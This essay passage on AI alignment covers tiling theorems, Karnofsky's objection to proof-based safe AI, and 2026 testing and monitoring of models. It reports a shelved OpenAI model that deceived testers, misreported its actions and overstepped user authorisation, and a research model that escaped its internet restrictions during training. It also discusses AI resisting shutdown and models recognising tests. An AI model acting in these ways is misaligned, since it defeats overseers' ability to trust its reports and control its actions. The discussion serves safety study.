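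Even a perfect tiling theorem would show only that an AI keeps the preferences it has. Arbital's *Reflective stability* gives the example of an AI that cares only about paperclips. Every AI it builds also cares only about paperclips, so its preferences are perfectly stable. For such a theorem to support the preference premise, people would still have to get the first AI's preferences right.

### Karnofsky's objection

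In 2012 the institute that Yudkowsky had co-founded, then called the Singularity Institute, hoped to do this with a theory of safe goals. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that this plan would be extraordinarily dangerous. He imagined that the institute had built a vastly superhuman AI, had a formal argument that its goals were safe, and had asked 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people to check it. If the institute then switched the AI on, he thought the chance of catastrophe would be over 90 per cent.

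Karnofsky based this mainly on the observation that complex plans usually fail when people can't test them and learn from the results. He quoted Wei Dai, who had pointed out that even after decades of practice, cryptographers often publish a proof that a scheme is secure and later find a mistake in the proof or something missing from its definition of "secure". Karnofsky added that the programmers might correctly build in values that turn out to be terrible, or the AI might have a flawed picture of the world that causes no trouble until the AI has already made large changes.

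He admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. Suppose a plan works only if ten independent things are all right. For the plan to have a 90 per cent chance of failure, each thing would need about a one-in-five chance of being wrong, since 0.8¹⁰ is about 0.11. If experts could reduce each of those chances to 1 per cent, the plan would fail only about 10 per cent of the time. The risk therefore depends heavily on how many errors 100 careful people would miss and whether they would all miss the same ones, which they might well do if they all accepted the same mistaken definition of safety.

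Karnofsky preferred AI that works like Google Maps, which calculates and displays the best route and lets the user decide whether to take it. People could question such a tool's plans and use it to test ideas about safe goals. This helps when they can judge the plan, as with a route, but much less when they could not recognise a good one. He also thought we should picture advanced AI as a tool by default, because practically all software worked that way. Developers now build many systems to act for long periods without asking anybody.

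The main reply to him is that some failures allow no second trial. Arbital argues that developers may have to solve a safety problem before the first AI with a certain ability exists. For example, an AI resists being switched off only if it knows that it is a computer with an off switch, understands that it can't achieve its goals once it is off, and can plan around this. Developers could switch off simpler systems a million times without trouble and still learn almost nothing about what the first system with all three abilities would do.

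This reply doesn't refute Karnofsky, because it gives no reason to think a theory would be right the first time. Together, the two arguments are more pessimistic than either alone, because theory is unreliable without trials and trials may not cover the case that matters. A reader of the Arbital entry recommended trying to design control methods that work across a wide range of abilities. With such methods, developers might learn from each system before building a slightly stronger one. This works only if each step is small enough for the lessons to carry over.

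### Testing preferences in 2026

Developers now rely mostly on tests. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, and in some it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

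Unlike the employers' 1,000 successful jobs, these tests can distinguish a model with the right preferences from one whose only aim is to finish or to look good, because they create situations in which the two would behave differently. The tests gave OpenAI a reason to hold back a model that was better by other measures. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to slack off when a task becomes difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised actions. A model that gives up easily seldom oversteps its authority to finish a task, so making it more persistent can reveal that it lacked the right preference all along.

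A failed test is usually more informative than a passed one. Suppose we think a model has a 0.5 chance of having acceptable preferences, and that acceptable models pass a test 95 per cent of the time and unacceptable ones 60 per cent. A failure lowers the chance to 0.11, but a pass raises it only to 0.61. If unacceptable models can detect that they are being tested and pass as often as acceptable ones, a pass leaves the chance at 0.5.

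A model that passes 1,000 independent tests could still have a true failure rate of about 3 in 1,000, since a model with that rate has a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. If it did a million similar jobs a day, it would fail about 3,000 of them. These figures assume that the tests resemble real use. An opponent who looks for weaknesses can cause failures much more often, as happened to the Go program KataGo.

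Test results can also reflect abilities as well as preferences. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the already released GPT-6 Astra more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. In such attacks, an attacker tampers with software that others depend on. The newer model may have had fewer scruples, or it may just have been better at attacks that the older ones would have failed at. The higher rate would matter to a release decision either way, but it doesn't measure the model's preferences alone.

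Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI will keep the underlying model and train it further for use in later versions. The further training could correct the faults, but tests that developers train against become a proxy, so developers also need new tests that played no part in the training.

They can also watch a system while it works. On 20 September an OpenAI research model (not GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Mint) that was supposed to have no internet access during training found a gap in the restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI got the feedback that Karnofsky wanted, and could act on it because nothing irreversible had happened. A more capable system might do much more in two and a half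 hours.

OpenAI also called that month for *safety cases*, which are written arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. A safety case for an AI could combine test results with what developers know about the design and with proofs about limited parts of the system, such as the program that controls its access to the internet. Whoever wrote it would have to state assumptions that might otherwise stay hidden, such as that the model can't recognise a test, and outsiders could then challenge those assumptions one at a time.

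A safety case for a limited task might only need to show that the system can't do much harm, which is easier than showing that its preferences are right. For instance, the office assistant's employers could let it draft payments but require a person to send them, so that bad preferences could do less harm.
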